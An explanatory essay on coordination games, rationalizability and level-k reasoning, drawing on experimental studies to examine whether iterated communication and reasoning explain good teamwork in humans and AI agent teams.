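# Iterated communication and rationalizability in human teams, and what they teach about AI teams

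## Coordination problems and the claim about human teams

Team members often have to act before they can see what the others will do, and the result depends on whether their choices fit together. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, this is a coordination problem. AI researchers study how people solve it because they want groups of software agents to do the same. *Iterated Reasoning with Mutual Information in Cooperative and Byzantine Decentralized Teaming* (Konan, Seraj and Gombolay, 2022) claims that high-performing human teams benefit from "hierarchical levels of iterated communication and rationalizability".

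The claim is that good teammates tell each other what they intend, more than once, and that each also works out what the others will probably do. "Hierarchical" refers here to levels of reasoning, not ranks in an organisation. A person guesses what a teammate will do, then what the teammate guesses about her, and so on. An action is "rationalizable", in the technical sense, if a rational player could choose it while believing that all the players are rational, that all believe this, and so on without end. Konan and colleagues use the claim to motivate a method of training software agents, and support it with a few citations, including one to a study of competitive games.

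The claim is hard to test as stated because "levels" could refer to any of four different series of steps, and a team might need many steps of one and none of another. We need a little game theory to tell them apart.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each combination of actions is for each player. A player's belief is the probability she gives to each thing the others might do. Her best response is the action with the highest average payoff for her, given that belief. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of actions, one per player, in which each action is a best response to the others.

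Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, points out that equilibrium combines two assumptions, the second much stronger than the first. The first is that each player chooses sensibly given her beliefs. Experiments suggest that motivated people who understand the game do so 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The second is that players' beliefs match what the others actually do, which needs an explanation. Players may have learned from similar games, or they may have reasoned their way to matching beliefs. The claim about human teams is a version of this last explanation in which the players also talk to each other.

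The simplest model of a team is a common-interest game. *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) defines a two-player game as having common interests if one pair of payoffs is strictly better for both players than every other pair. Two of the three games below meet this definition. In each table, one player chooses the row and the other chooses the column at the same time. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

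### Hi-Lo: finding a reason for the obvious choice

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Explaining Strategic Coordination* (Colman, Pulford and Lawrence, 2014) illustrates Hi-Lo with two tennis doubles partners who have not discussed the next serve. The server can aim wide or down the centre, and the partner at the net must prepare for one or the other. They are twice as likely to win the point if both choose wide as if both choose centre, and they have no chance if they choose differently.

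Nearly everyone sees at once that both players should choose High. Colman and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 96 per cent of players did. It is harder to explain why. If her partner chooses Low, a player does better by choosing Low too, so she needs a reason to expect High from him. But he has a reason to choose High only if he expects it from her. (High, High) and (Low, Low) are both equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium does not favour either.

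Colman and colleagues reject a simple argument for choosing High, which assumes that the partner is equally likely to choose either option. On that assumption, High yields 1 on average and Low yields ½, so a player should choose High. But if the argument were valid, the partner would follow it too and choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption of even odds. This objection is sound for players who have common knowledge of each other's rationality, meaning that everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. It is weaker for ordinary people, who may not have thought about their partner's reasoning yet.

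Selfishness does not cause the problem either. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) considers players who each give some weight to the other's payoff. This does not change the payoff table, because the two payoffs in every cell are already equal, so even perfectly generous partners face the same circular reasoning.

### Stag Hunt: reassurance

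| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The story comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. These payoffs are from the game theorist Robert Aumann's version, in which a hunter who goes after hares does slightly worse if the other hunter does too. Gold and Colman suggest this may be because they chase the same hare.

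Again there are two equilibria in which neither player randomises, (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare). Game theorists call (Stag, Stag) payoff-dominant, because it gives each player more than any other equilibrium does. But choosing Stag is now risky. If a hunter believes that her partner will choose Stag with probability p, Stag gives her 9p on average and Hare gives her 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p. Stag is therefore better only if p is greater than 7/8, so a hunter who is 80 per cent sure that her partner will choose Stag should still choose Hare.

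This makes (Hare, Hare) risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant action is the best response to a partner who is equally likely to do either. Against such a partner, Hare has an expected payoff of 7.5 and Stag has 4.5. In Hi-Lo, High is the better choice whenever the partner is more than 1/3 likely to choose it, so it is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant. In the Stag Hunt the two criteria conflict, because (Stag, Stag) is payoff-dominant. Each hunter wants the stag and may know that the other wants it too, but she lacks enough confidence that the other will act on that wish.

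Neither criterion predicts very well what people do. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments on Stag Hunts with various payoffs, in which 970 participants played without talking beforehand. For each version, they calculated the highest probability of the partner choosing Hare at which Stag is still worth choosing. They call this the basin of attraction of Stag, and for the payoffs above it is 1/8, the bottom of the range in their data. People chose Stag more often where the basin was larger. Yet among versions with a basin between 0.1 and 0.5, the share choosing Stag in the eighth round ranged from none to 90 per cent, and in some sessions everyone chose Stag although Hare was risk-dominant.

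Teams of AI agents can face the same structure. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which two language-model agents each either make a query or work locally. Each agent receives 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if both work locally. If only one queries, it loses 0.10 and its partner receives 0.50. By the same calculation as for the hunters, an agent does better by querying only if its partner is more than 90 per cent likely to query.

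### Battle of the Sexes: breaking a tie

| | Fights | Ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Fights | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ballet | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Two people want to spend the evening together. The row player would rather watch the boxing and the column player would rather watch the ballet, but each would give up their favourite to be together. This is not a common-interest game, since no outcome is best for both. It still describes much teamwork, where everyone agrees that the team must follow one plan but each member prefers her own.

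Reassurance would not help here, because each player can be sure that the other wants to meet and still not know where to go. Their positions are symmetric, so any argument for one player to insist on their favourite, or to give way, applies equally to the other. If nothing distinguishes their roles, Crawford takes the natural equilibrium to be one in which each randomises, choosing their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet at the boxing with probability 2/9 and at the ballet with probability 2/9, and miss each other with probability 5/9. Each can expect a payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 that a player gets by giving way to a partner who insists. In experiments, people do somewhat better than this even without talking.

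The Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes have also become standard tests for AI systems. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes both games, with different payoffs.

### Four series of steps

In an interview with Yascha Mounk, the psychologist Steven Pinker describes two friends who want to meet for coffee, one who likes Peet's and one who likes Starbucks. With a few details added, the example contains everything that the claim about teams conflates. Ana, who prefers Peet's, and Ben, who prefers Starbucks, both care more about meeting than about the coffee. The museum also has a café, which is next to Ben's office and far from Ana's.

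Bad actions can be eliminated in rounds. Ana would rather drink coffee alone nearby than cross the city to the museum, even to see Ben. The museum is therefore strictly dominated for her, meaning that another action is better for her whatever Ben does, and the first round eliminates it. Ben dislikes the museum's coffee and would go there only for Ana's company, so if he believes that she is rational, he can rule it out too in a second round. The process then stops, because Starbucks is best for either of them if the other goes there, and the same is true of Peet's. No action can be eliminated in Hi-Lo, the Stag Hunt or the Battle of the Sexes, since every action is the best response to something the partner might do.

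Ana can still keep reasoning about what Ben will do. If he goes to Starbucks out of habit, she should go there too. But if he has thought one step ahead and expects her to go to Peet's out of habit, he will go to Peet's, and so should she. If she reasons one step further, she should go to Starbucks again. These steps are levels of reasoning in one person's head, and the choice at each level is a best response to the level below. Elimination only rules out actions, while a player at each level of reasoning picks one, and may pick a different one at the next level. Crawford notes that in a two-player game, the choice of a level-k reasoner, who thinks k steps up from a partner who does not think strategically, always survives k rounds of elimination. But an action can survive elimination without being chosen at any level. In the Stag Hunt, both actions survive every round, yet a player who starts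 by assuming that their partner chooses at random will pick Hare at every level.

The number of levels a person appears to use may not measure how far she can reason. In the model in Liu (2024), *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, players can reason about each other's rationality without limit, but a player at level k is certain that her partner is at some lower level, and everyone takes this pattern for granted. She stops after at most k steps because going further would change nothing. In almost all games, she makes the same choices as a player in the cognitive hierarchy model, a standard account of limited reasoning in which each player best responds to a mixture of all lower levels. A person's choices alone therefore cannot show whether she stopped because she could not go further or because she saw no need to.

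Ana could also text Ben "Peet's at five?", which would be one round of one-way messages. If they text each other at the same moment, each naming a favourite, that is one round of two-way messages, and they will need another. Game theorists call such texts cheap talk because they bind no one and don't change the payoffs. Unlike a level of reasoning, which happens in one person's head, a round of messages happens between people.

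Suppose now that Ana's text arrives. Ben knows the plan, but Ana does not know that he knows. She learns this from his reply, but he does not know whether she has read it. He learns that she has from her thumbs-up, but she does not know whether he has seen that. Each message that gets through adds one level of knowledge about what the other knows, but no number of messages produces common knowledge. A phone call, as Pinker says, produces it at once, because each person can hear that the other is hearing them. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) reports experiments in which people seemed to recognise common knowledge without working through the levels. When two characters in a story had watched an event side by side, participants' average confidence that both knew of it was 87.7 per cent. It was still 72.5 per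 cent for a statement with six layers of knowledge about knowledge, far more than most people can hold in mind.

In Konan and colleagues' software agents, a single number k sets both how many times neighbouring agents exchange their provisional choices and how many levels deep they reason. For people, the two can vary separately. Ana can reason four levels deep without sending a message, or she can settle the matter with one call and hardly any thought about what Ben is thinking.

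## Rationalizability: what follows from believing that others are rational

A player can eliminate bad actions in rounds by assuming only that her teammates are rational, that they assume the same of her, and so on. She needs no messages and no theory of how far her teammates think. The economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce each formally defined this idea in 1984, two years after the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn did something similar. Because the definition is exact, we can check which team successes it could explain.

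### The definition, round by round

Schipper and Zhou (2024), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, present the definition of rationalizability as a procedure. An action survives the first round if it is a best response to at least one belief that the player could have about what the others will do. The surviving actions are 1-rationalizable. The second round applies the same test but allows only beliefs that give no probability to the actions discarded in the first round. The actions that survive it are 2-rationalizable. In general, if Rₖ is the set of actions that survive k rounds, then Rₖ₊₁ contains every action that is a best response to some belief about the other players' actions in Rₖ. An action is rationalizable if it survives every round.

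Each round adds a layer of belief. A rational player chooses a 1-rationalizable action. If she also believes that the others are rational, she chooses a 2-rationalizable action, and if she also believes that they believe this about each other and about her, she chooses a 3-rationalizable one. Common belief in rationality means that these layers continue without end, and the actions open to players who hold it are called rationalizable. Unlike equilibrium, rationalizability allows players to be wrong about what the others will do. Two people can both be rational, and certain of each other's rationality, while each expects an action that the other will not take.

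At every round, the procedure leaves the same actions as repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated actions, as Schipper and Zhou note. This equivalence requires counting an action as dominated if a random mixture of other actions is always better. Suppose one action always gives a player 1, a second gives her 3 if her partner goes left and 0 if he goes right, and a third gives her 0 if he goes left and 3 if he goes right. Neither the second nor the third is always better than the first, but tossing a coin between them gives her 1.5 on average whatever he does, so the first action is strictly dominated. It is also never a best response, because whatever she believes about his choice, the second or the third has an expected payoff of at least 1.5. With three or more players, the equivalence also requires allowing a player to believe that the others' choices are correlated, because requiring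 her to treat them as independent can rule out further actions.

### Two games that the procedure solves

Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, describe what they call the Vulnerability Game:

| | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 11, 11 | 0, 10 |
| L | 10, 10 | 10, 9 |

The column player gets 1 more from H than from L whatever the row player does, so the first round eliminates L for him. It eliminates nothing for the row player, because H is her best response to H and L is her best response to L. But if she believes that he is rational, she can rule out his L. H then gives her 11 and L gives her 10, so the second round eliminates her L. This leaves only (H, H), the best outcome for both. This is a common-interest game, so it describes a team. The team needs only rationality and one layer of belief in it to reach that outcome.

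A guessing game takes many more rounds. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and earns more the closer she comes to two thirds of the average of the others' numbers. That average is at most 100, so the target is at most 66.7, and guessing 66.7 always earns more than guessing any higher number. The first round therefore eliminates every number above 66.7. The second round lowers the limit to 44.4, because the others' numbers are now at most 66.7, and the next two rounds lower it to 29.6 and 19.8. After k rounds the highest surviving number is 100 × (2/3)ᵏ, and only 0 survives every round. *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023) uses a version with two players and whole numbers from 1 to 100. In that version, the limits after the first four rounds are 67, 45, 30 and 20, and only 1 is left after eleven rounds.

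The payoff rule matters here. In the better-known contest that the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran, only the closest guess wins a prize. A guess of 90 may then do no worse than a guess of 60, since both may lose, so 90 is not strictly dominated.

### Games in which every action survives

The table shows which beliefs support each action in Hi-Lo, the Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes:

| Game and player | Action | Belief that supports it |
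|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo, either player | High | Partner is more than 1/3 likely to choose High |
| | Low | Partner is less than 1/3 likely to choose High |
| Stag Hunt, either player | Stag | Partner is more than 7/8 likely to choose Stag |
| | Hare | Partner is less than 7/8 likely to choose Stag |
| Battle of the Sexes, row player | Fights | Partner is more than 1/3 likely to choose Fights |
| | Ballet | Partner is less than 1/3 likely to choose Fights |
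| Battle of the Sexes, column player | Fights | Partner is more than 2/3 likely to choose Fights |
| | Ballet | Partner is less than 2/3 likely to choose Fights |

The first round therefore discards nothing, so every later round starts from the same beliefs and discards nothing either. A player can choose Low in Hi-Lo because she expects her partner to choose Low, and she can expect that because she thinks he expects Low from her. She can extend this reasoning to any number of layers without attributing a mistake to anyone.

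Her partner may choose High for equally good reasons. They then score nothing, although both are rational and have common belief in rationality. If a team reliably chooses (High, High) or (Stag, Stag), something other than rationalizability must explain it.

Larger teams have the same problem. In *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017) study games in which all players win or lose together. In these games, one choice strictly dominates another only if the first is certain to win and the second certain to lose, so strict dominance rarely applies.

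Their running example has three robbers who want to steal a cake. Casper has a crowbar, Jesper a ladder and Jonathan a lantern. They can get in through the front door with the crowbar or through the basement with the lantern, and either way they need the ladder to reach the cake. A policeman scatters them before they agree on a plan, and each must decide alone where to go.

Casper's crowbar is no use in the basement, so going to the front door can never hurt the team and may help it. By the same reasoning, Jonathan should go to the basement. Jesper will then find the right partner at either entrance. But rationalizability also allows Casper to go to the basement. If he is certain that the other two are going there, the team will succeed wherever he goes, so both choices are best responses. To solve the problem, the robbers need a slightly stronger principle, which rules out a choice that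 is never better than another and sometimes worse.

### Too weak in some games, too strong in others

Ellingsen and Östling object that rationalizability limits players' beliefs too little in some games and far more than is realistic in others. In the Battle of the Sexes and the Stag Hunt, it doesn't limit them at all. It therefore doesn't predict how the players would do without talking, which leaves no baseline for judging whether talking helps.

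Ellingsen and Östling use the example of the Vulnerability Game, where the row player risks losing 10 to gain 1. The risk is worth taking only if 11p is greater than 10, where p is the probability that her partner chooses H, so she must be about 91 per cent sure that he will. Rationalizability requires her to be completely sure. But if he chooses sensibly only 80 to 90 per cent of the time, as Crawford's figures suggest, she should choose L. Ellingsen and Östling expect many people to do so.

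They add that her doubt would make her listen if her partner told her that he was going to choose H. If she were certain that he was rational, the message would be no use to her. This game is therefore awkward for the claim that good teams benefit from communication and rationalizability together.

The guessing game raises the same difficulty with more layers of belief about other players. Crawford (2014), in *Behavioural Economics*, reports that most people's first guesses in Nagel's contest and similar ones are consistent with zero to three rounds of elimination. He says that people who are rational themselves are seldom certain that others are, or that others believe it of each other. They therefore will not guess 0, and should not. If the others' guesses average 30, a player should guess 20, however many rounds she can work through.

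One reply is that rationalizability was meant to show what rationality implies, not to predict what people will do. Schipper and Zhou compare theories that differ in one assumption to learn what that assumption contributes. They say they do not want to enter another theory in a "horse race" to predict behaviour. For example, level-k models predict more precisely than rationalizability because they begin from a fixed guess about what an unthinking player would do. But Schipper and Zhou show that any rationalizable action is a level-1 choice for some starting guess, so the extra precision comes entirely from an assumption the models do not explain.

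There is also some evidence that people's beliefs are as varied as rationalizability allows. *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* (Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland, 2025) tested the assumption, common to level-k and related models, that each player expects her opponent to reason less far than she does. Participants played two games and then stated how much each was worth to them. The opponent had a dominant action in one game, and the models predict that a participant who believes her opponent is rational will value the other game more. Among participants who believed their opponent was rational, 64 per cent of choices contradicted this prediction but were consistent with 2-rationalizability. This is only modest support, because rationalizability permits so much that it is hard to contradict.

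The reply is a fair defence of the concept, but it does not support the claim about teams. If rationalizability only describes what rational players may do, it cannot explain why one team coordinates and another equally rational team does not.

### How many layers people use

It is hard to tell from a single choice how many layers of belief a person has used. In Chen and colleagues' example of a guessing game, the target is half of the partner's number. A player who guesses 1 may have worked through every round of reasoning, or she may simply expect her partner to guess 2.

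Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, addressed this problem with ring games. Four players each choose a, b or c. Each player's pay depends on her own choice and the next player's, with player 4's pay depending on player 1's choice. One of player 4's actions is strictly dominant, so she only has to be rational to choose correctly. Player 3 must also believe that player 4 is rational. Player 2 needs one more layer of belief than player 3, and player 1 needs two more.

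Each participant took all four positions in two such games. The games differed only in player 4's pay table, which made a different action dominant for player 4 in each. In Chen and colleagues' slightly altered version, player 4's correct choice changes from b to c, player 3's from c to b, player 2's from c to a and player 1's from b to c. A participant in position 1 who does not think as far as player 4 has no reason to change her choice, because everything she considers is the same in both games. The farthest position from player 4 at which she switches correctly therefore indicates how many layers she uses.

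By this measure, Kneeland found that 93 per cent of participants were rational and 71 per cent also believed that others were. The share fell to 44 per cent with one more layer of belief and 22 per cent with at least two more. So about seven in ten participants showed the kind of reasoning that solves the Vulnerability Game. If 93 per cent of column players choose H, the row player is right to choose it too, though she gains only 0.23 on average.

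These shares may not transfer to other tasks. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) argue that the choice of game can distort the measured order of rationality enough to invalidate the measurement. Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 version, in which the correlation between people's levels in ring games and in guessing contests was only 0.10. Researchers have nevertheless started using ring games to test AI systems. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) puts five players in a ring, where each earns a bonus for choosing a number exactly 3 below her left-hand neighbour's.

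A person who stops reasoning after two layers may be unable to go further, or she may doubt that the others would follow. Chen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with 293 students in Taiwan, who played ring games and guessing games in two conditions. In one condition, the students played with computers. According to the instructions, the computers tried to earn as much as possible, expected every participant to do the same, and believed that every participant knew what the computers were trying to do. In the other condition, the students played against choices that other participants had made earlier.

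Over 97 per cent of participants chose the dominant action as player 4, whether they played against people or computers. In the other three positions, correct choices were 10 to 15 percentage points more common against computers, so doubt about other people explains part of the shortfall, but not most of it. Even against computers, only 37 per cent chose correctly in both games as player 2, compared with 23 per cent against people. Many participants preferred safety. As player 1, 38 per cent against computers and 44 per cent against people chose the action with the highest guaranteed pay in both games.

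When playing against computers, 38 per cent of participants showed the same order of rationality in the ring games and the guessing games, 6 percentage points more than expected by chance. The published version of *Measuring higher-order rationality with belief control* adds that people at intermediate levels were inconsistent from one game to the other.

In *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, Grehl and Tutić (2015) found no sign that doubt about others matters. They tested 269 people in Leipzig, first on a game in which beliefs about the other player are irrelevant. The player and an algorithm take turns adding a small number to a running total, and whoever reaches the target wins. If the target is 11 and each number must be 1, 2 or 3, the first player can guarantee a win by bringing the total to 3, then 7, then 11. 87 per cent could reliably win games that required two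 correct choices but not those that required three. Only 6 per cent could reliably manage three, and nobody managed four.

The participants then played the dirty faces game. Each player is of type X or type O and can see everyone's type except her own. All of them hear that there is at least one X. In each turn, everyone announces her own type or says that she does not know it. A player who sees no X knows at once that she must be one. If she sees exactly one X and that player says "I don't know" in the first turn, he must be looking at another X, which can only be her. Each further X that she sees adds a step. Each participant played seven games with an algorithm that she knew to be perfectly logical and between seven and ten with other participants. The table shows how often they reasoned correctly:

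| Steps needed | With the algorithm | With people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 78% |
| 2 | 49% | 70% |
| 3 | 21% | 22% |
| 4 | 12% | 7% |

If doubt about others were holding people back, they should have done better with the algorithm. Overall they solved 36.6 per cent of games with it and 41.9 per cent with people, and the difference disappeared once Grehl and Tutić allowed for difficulty and practice. The gap at one step, where nobody else's rationality matters, seems to come from players who pretended not to know their type to fool the others. The comparison is imperfect because Grehl and Tutić left out most of the games in which a human partner of type X had visibly made a mistake, since the theory then gives no clear answer. They also warn that the dirty faces game may be so hard that inexperienced players never get as far as considering their partners' rationality.

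That warning may explain why the two experiments disagree. A ring game shows every player's payoffs in tables, so more people can follow the reasoning far enough for doubt about the others to affect their choice. Chen and colleagues also cite Jin (2021), who used a sequential version of the ring games and found that limited ability stopped about half of the people at the second and third orders. Practice together or a message might reassure teammates who hold back because they doubt each other, but those who cannot follow the steps would need a simpler task or another way of coordinating.

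## Levels of reasoning about other players

Rationalizability leaves both actions open in the Stag Hunt because it lets a player start from any belief about her partner. Level-k models fix that starting belief and limit the number of reasoning steps that follow. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed one in 1994, and Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, used a similar one to explain how people play a game for the first time. With such a model, we can ask whether a team does better when its members reason through more steps.

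### Level-k reasoning

Level 0 is an imaginary player who does not think strategically. Researchers usually assume she chooses every action with equal probability. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. Every player above level 0 is rational and understands the game, but each is certain that everyone else is exactly one level below her.

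Few real people seem to play as level 0, so Schipper and Zhou treat it as a belief that level-1 players hold. According to Crawford, most estimates put people mainly at levels 1, 2 and 3. Schipper and Zhou say that nobody knows how these levels relate to what happens in the brain. They also say that "level-k best response" would be a better name than "level-k thinking".

A level-k choice is always k-rationalizable, because the two definitions differ only at the start. A level-1 action is a best response to one particular belief, so it survives the first round of elimination. A level-2 player is certain that her partner will choose a level-1 action. The second round allows this belief, so her best response survives, and the same argument applies at every later step.

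In the guessing game where the target is two thirds of the average, the fixed starting belief narrows the prediction from a range to a single number. Two rounds of elimination leave every number up to 44.4. But random guesses between 0 and 100 average 50, so a level-1 player guesses two thirds of that, or 33.3, and a level-2 player guesses two thirds of 33.3, or 22.2.

### The cognitive hierarchy

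It is odd for a level-5 player to be certain that everyone else is at level 4. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, instead let each player believe that the others are spread over all the levels below hers. The share of people at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τᵏ / k!

Here τ (tau) is the average number of steps. Under the formula, level k is τ/k times as common as level k − 1, so high levels quickly become rare. Camerer and colleagues justify this by the limits of working memory, since a player at each level must do all the calculations of the lower levels and then combine them. In four of five data sets, the formula fitted almost as well as a model with a separate share for every level up to 7.

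A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below her but ignores everyone at her own level or above. She therefore believes that the share of people at a lower level h is:

gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

The table shows the result for τ = 1.5, the value that Camerer and colleagues suggest for predicting play in new games.

| Level | Actual share | Share according to a level-2 player | Share according to a level-3 player |
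|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 40% | 28% |
| 1 | 33% | 60% | 41% |
| 2 | 25% | 0% | 31% |
| 3 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 or more | 7% | 0% | 0% |

In the guessing game, the level-2 player in this table expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7. Players at higher levels have more accurate beliefs, and after a few steps they gain little from thinking further. In the simpler level-k model, players' beliefs become less accurate as their level rises.

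The difference matters in the Vulnerability Game, where the column player always does better with H and the row player should choose H only if she is about 91 per cent sure that he will. In the simpler model, a level-2 row player is certain that he will choose H, so she does too. In the hierarchy with τ = 1.5, she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that he is at level 0 and so chooses L half the time. That makes her only 80 per cent sure that he will choose H, so she chooses L. Even a row player with unlimited steps of reasoning would be only 89 per cent sure and would also choose L.

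The second round of elimination discards the row player's L, so choices in the hierarchy need not be k-rationalizable. Crawford (2017) also notes this possibility in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*. Still, the hierarchy captures the doubt that led Ellingsen and Östling to expect many people to choose L.

### What depth does for a team

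This table shows what players at each level choose in the three basic games if level 0 chooses at random:

| Level | Hi-Lo | Stag Hunt | Battle of the Sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Hare | Own favourite |
| 2 | High | Hare | Partner's favourite |
| 3 | High | Hare | Own favourite |
| 4 | High | Hare | Partner's favourite |

In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player chooses High by the even-odds argument that Colman and colleagues reject. She can use it without contradiction because she believes her partner is not thinking at all.

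In the Stag Hunt, players at level 1 and above all choose Hare, because it is the best response both to a random partner and to a partner who chooses Hare. Two level-10 players earn 7 each, the same as two level-1 players, although they would earn 9 each if both chose Stag. Crawford reports that most people choose Hare when they first play games like this, though a few choose Stag.

Camerer and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why larger groups do worse. In their version, Stag pays 1 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise, while Hare always pays x. A level-1 player with one partner expects Stag to succeed half the time, so she chooses it if x is below ½. With two partners, she expects both to choose Stag only a quarter of the time, so x must be below ¼. In the model, if x is 0.4 and τ is 1.5, 89 per cent of players choose Stag in pairs, but 89 per cent choose Hare in groups of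 three. Larger groups also end up with the worse outcome more often in experiments.

In the Battle of the Sexes, two players who reason at the same level always go to different places, whether they are both at level 1 or both at level 20. A level-1 player thinks her partner is equally likely to go to either place, so she goes to her own favourite. A level-2 player expects her partner to do that, so she goes to her partner's favourite. A level-3 player expects her partner to give way, so she goes to her own favourite, and the choice keeps alternating at higher levels.

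If a share q of the population insists and pairs form at random, the two players meet with probability 2q(1 − q). This is highest when q is ½, as in Crawford's example of a population split evenly between levels 1 and 2. Pairs then meet half the time, compared with 4/9 in the symmetric equilibrium. They meet because the level-2 players predict what a level-1 partner will do and adapt to it, but the level-2 players earn only ½ on average, while the level-1 players earn 1.

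The advantage is smaller in the cognitive hierarchy model. With τ = 1.5, everyone at level 3 or above insists, because too few people at lower levels insist for giving way to be worthwhile. Pairs meet 46 per cent of the time.

Differences in depth of reasoning may also help larger groups divide up a task. In the market entry games that Camerer and colleagues discuss, each player decides whether to enter a market that has room for only some players. Entering pays 1 if there is room for everyone who enters and 0 if there isn't, and staying out pays ½. The number who enter rises and falls with the room available, even when players can't talk to each other. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman said this "looks like magic". In the hierarchy, higher-level players predict how many lower-level players will enter, then enter if they expect room to be left, as if they were choosing after them.

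### How far people reason

Nagel's guessing contests are the classic evidence on levels of reasoning. Each group of 15 to 18 people played four rounds, and in each round the guess closest to a target won 20 Deutschmarks (about $13 at the time). The target was half the average guess in three groups, two thirds of it in four groups and four thirds of it in three groups.

When the target was two thirds of the average, the mean first guess was 36.7, and nobody guessed 0. In these groups and those with a target of half the average, almost half of the first guesses were close to the level 1 or level 2 guess. In all the groups, only 6 to 10 per cent of guesses were at level 3 or beyond. Reasoning at those higher levels would not have helped, since the winning guess in the two-thirds groups was about 25, close to level 2.

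The groups with a target of four thirds help separate levels of reasoning from rounds of elimination. No number is dominated in that game, so elimination rules out no guesses. But a level-1 player guesses 66.7, four thirds of 50, which is close to the median guess of 66.

Guesses in the other groups fell towards the equilibrium of 0 over the four rounds because each round gave people a lower starting point for the next. Nagel measured each guess against the previous round's average and found that level 2 remained the most common, so the fall did not come from people thinking further ahead. Shared experience can therefore bring people's choices together without making them reason more deeply.

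In 2006, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford used 16 two-person guessing games to get stronger evidence than a single guess provides. Each player has her own range of permitted guesses and her own target, which is 0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5 times her partner's guess. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) describes these games.

Suppose Ana may guess from 100 to 500 with a target of 0.7, and Ben from 300 to 900 with a target of 1.5. At level 1, Ana expects Ben to guess 600 on average, so she guesses 0.7 times that, or 420. At level 2, she expects him to guess 450, which is 1.5 times the middle of her range, so she guesses 315. The ranges and targets change from game to game, so each level produces its own series of guesses, which a person is unlikely to match by accident.

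A fairly large share of participants made exactly the guesses that one of the levels predicts. Costa-Gomes and Crawford also recorded which ranges and targets people looked up before guessing, and the lookups supported the classification. Other researchers have looked for signs of depth of reasoning in the messages people write to teammates.

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for each of 60 games of several kinds. The median was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. In guessing contests, the estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists.

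### Whether a person has a level

If depth of reasoning were a lasting trait, a manager could measure it and put together a team accordingly. Georganas and colleagues tested whether it is, using four games they designed, in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other, and six guessing games like those of Costa-Gomes and Crawford. People's levels were moderately stable across the undercutting games but not at all stable across the guessing games. People's levels in one family of games did not predict their levels in the other, and knowing which of two people had reasoned further in one family did not help predict who would do so in the other.

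The guessing games also gave less support to the level-k model than they had in 2006, because participants matched its predicted numbers exactly much less often. Georganas and colleagues suspect that the earlier instructions partly explain the difference. Those instructions were longer and came with a test in which participants had to calculate best responses, which may have taught some of them to reason in levels.

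Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models*, tested whether people reason at the same level across almost identical games. In the working-paper version, 224 students in Valencia played five kinds of game, with four variants of each. In one kind, which resembles teamwork, two players each choose an effort from 110 to 200, in steps of 10. Each receives the lower of the two efforts minus a cost of 20 or 80 per cent of her own effort.

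A level-1 player thinks her partner's effort is random, so only her own cost matters. She chooses 180 or 190 if her cost is low and 120 or 130 if it is high. A level-2 player predicts her partner's effort from his cost and does best by matching it, so her own cost makes no difference. A level-3 player again responds only to her own cost. A person with a fixed level should therefore respond to only one player's cost.

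Few people kept to one level across games. In each of the three kinds of game where levels could be tested, about a fifth of participants fitted level 1 and almost none fitted level 2. Only one person fitted the same level in all three. Cooper and colleagues also used a statistical model that allowed for random mistakes, and it still classified 89 per cent of participants as switching between levels. Tiredness does not explain the switching, because in the last kind of game, participants avoided strictly dominated actions in 98 per cent of the choices that included any.

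The mixture of levels in the whole group was much more stable. After fitting their model to four kinds of game, Cooper and colleagues could predict the overall pattern of choices in the fifth quite well. This is more useful to an economist studying a market than to someone with one teammate, who needs to know what that person will do next.

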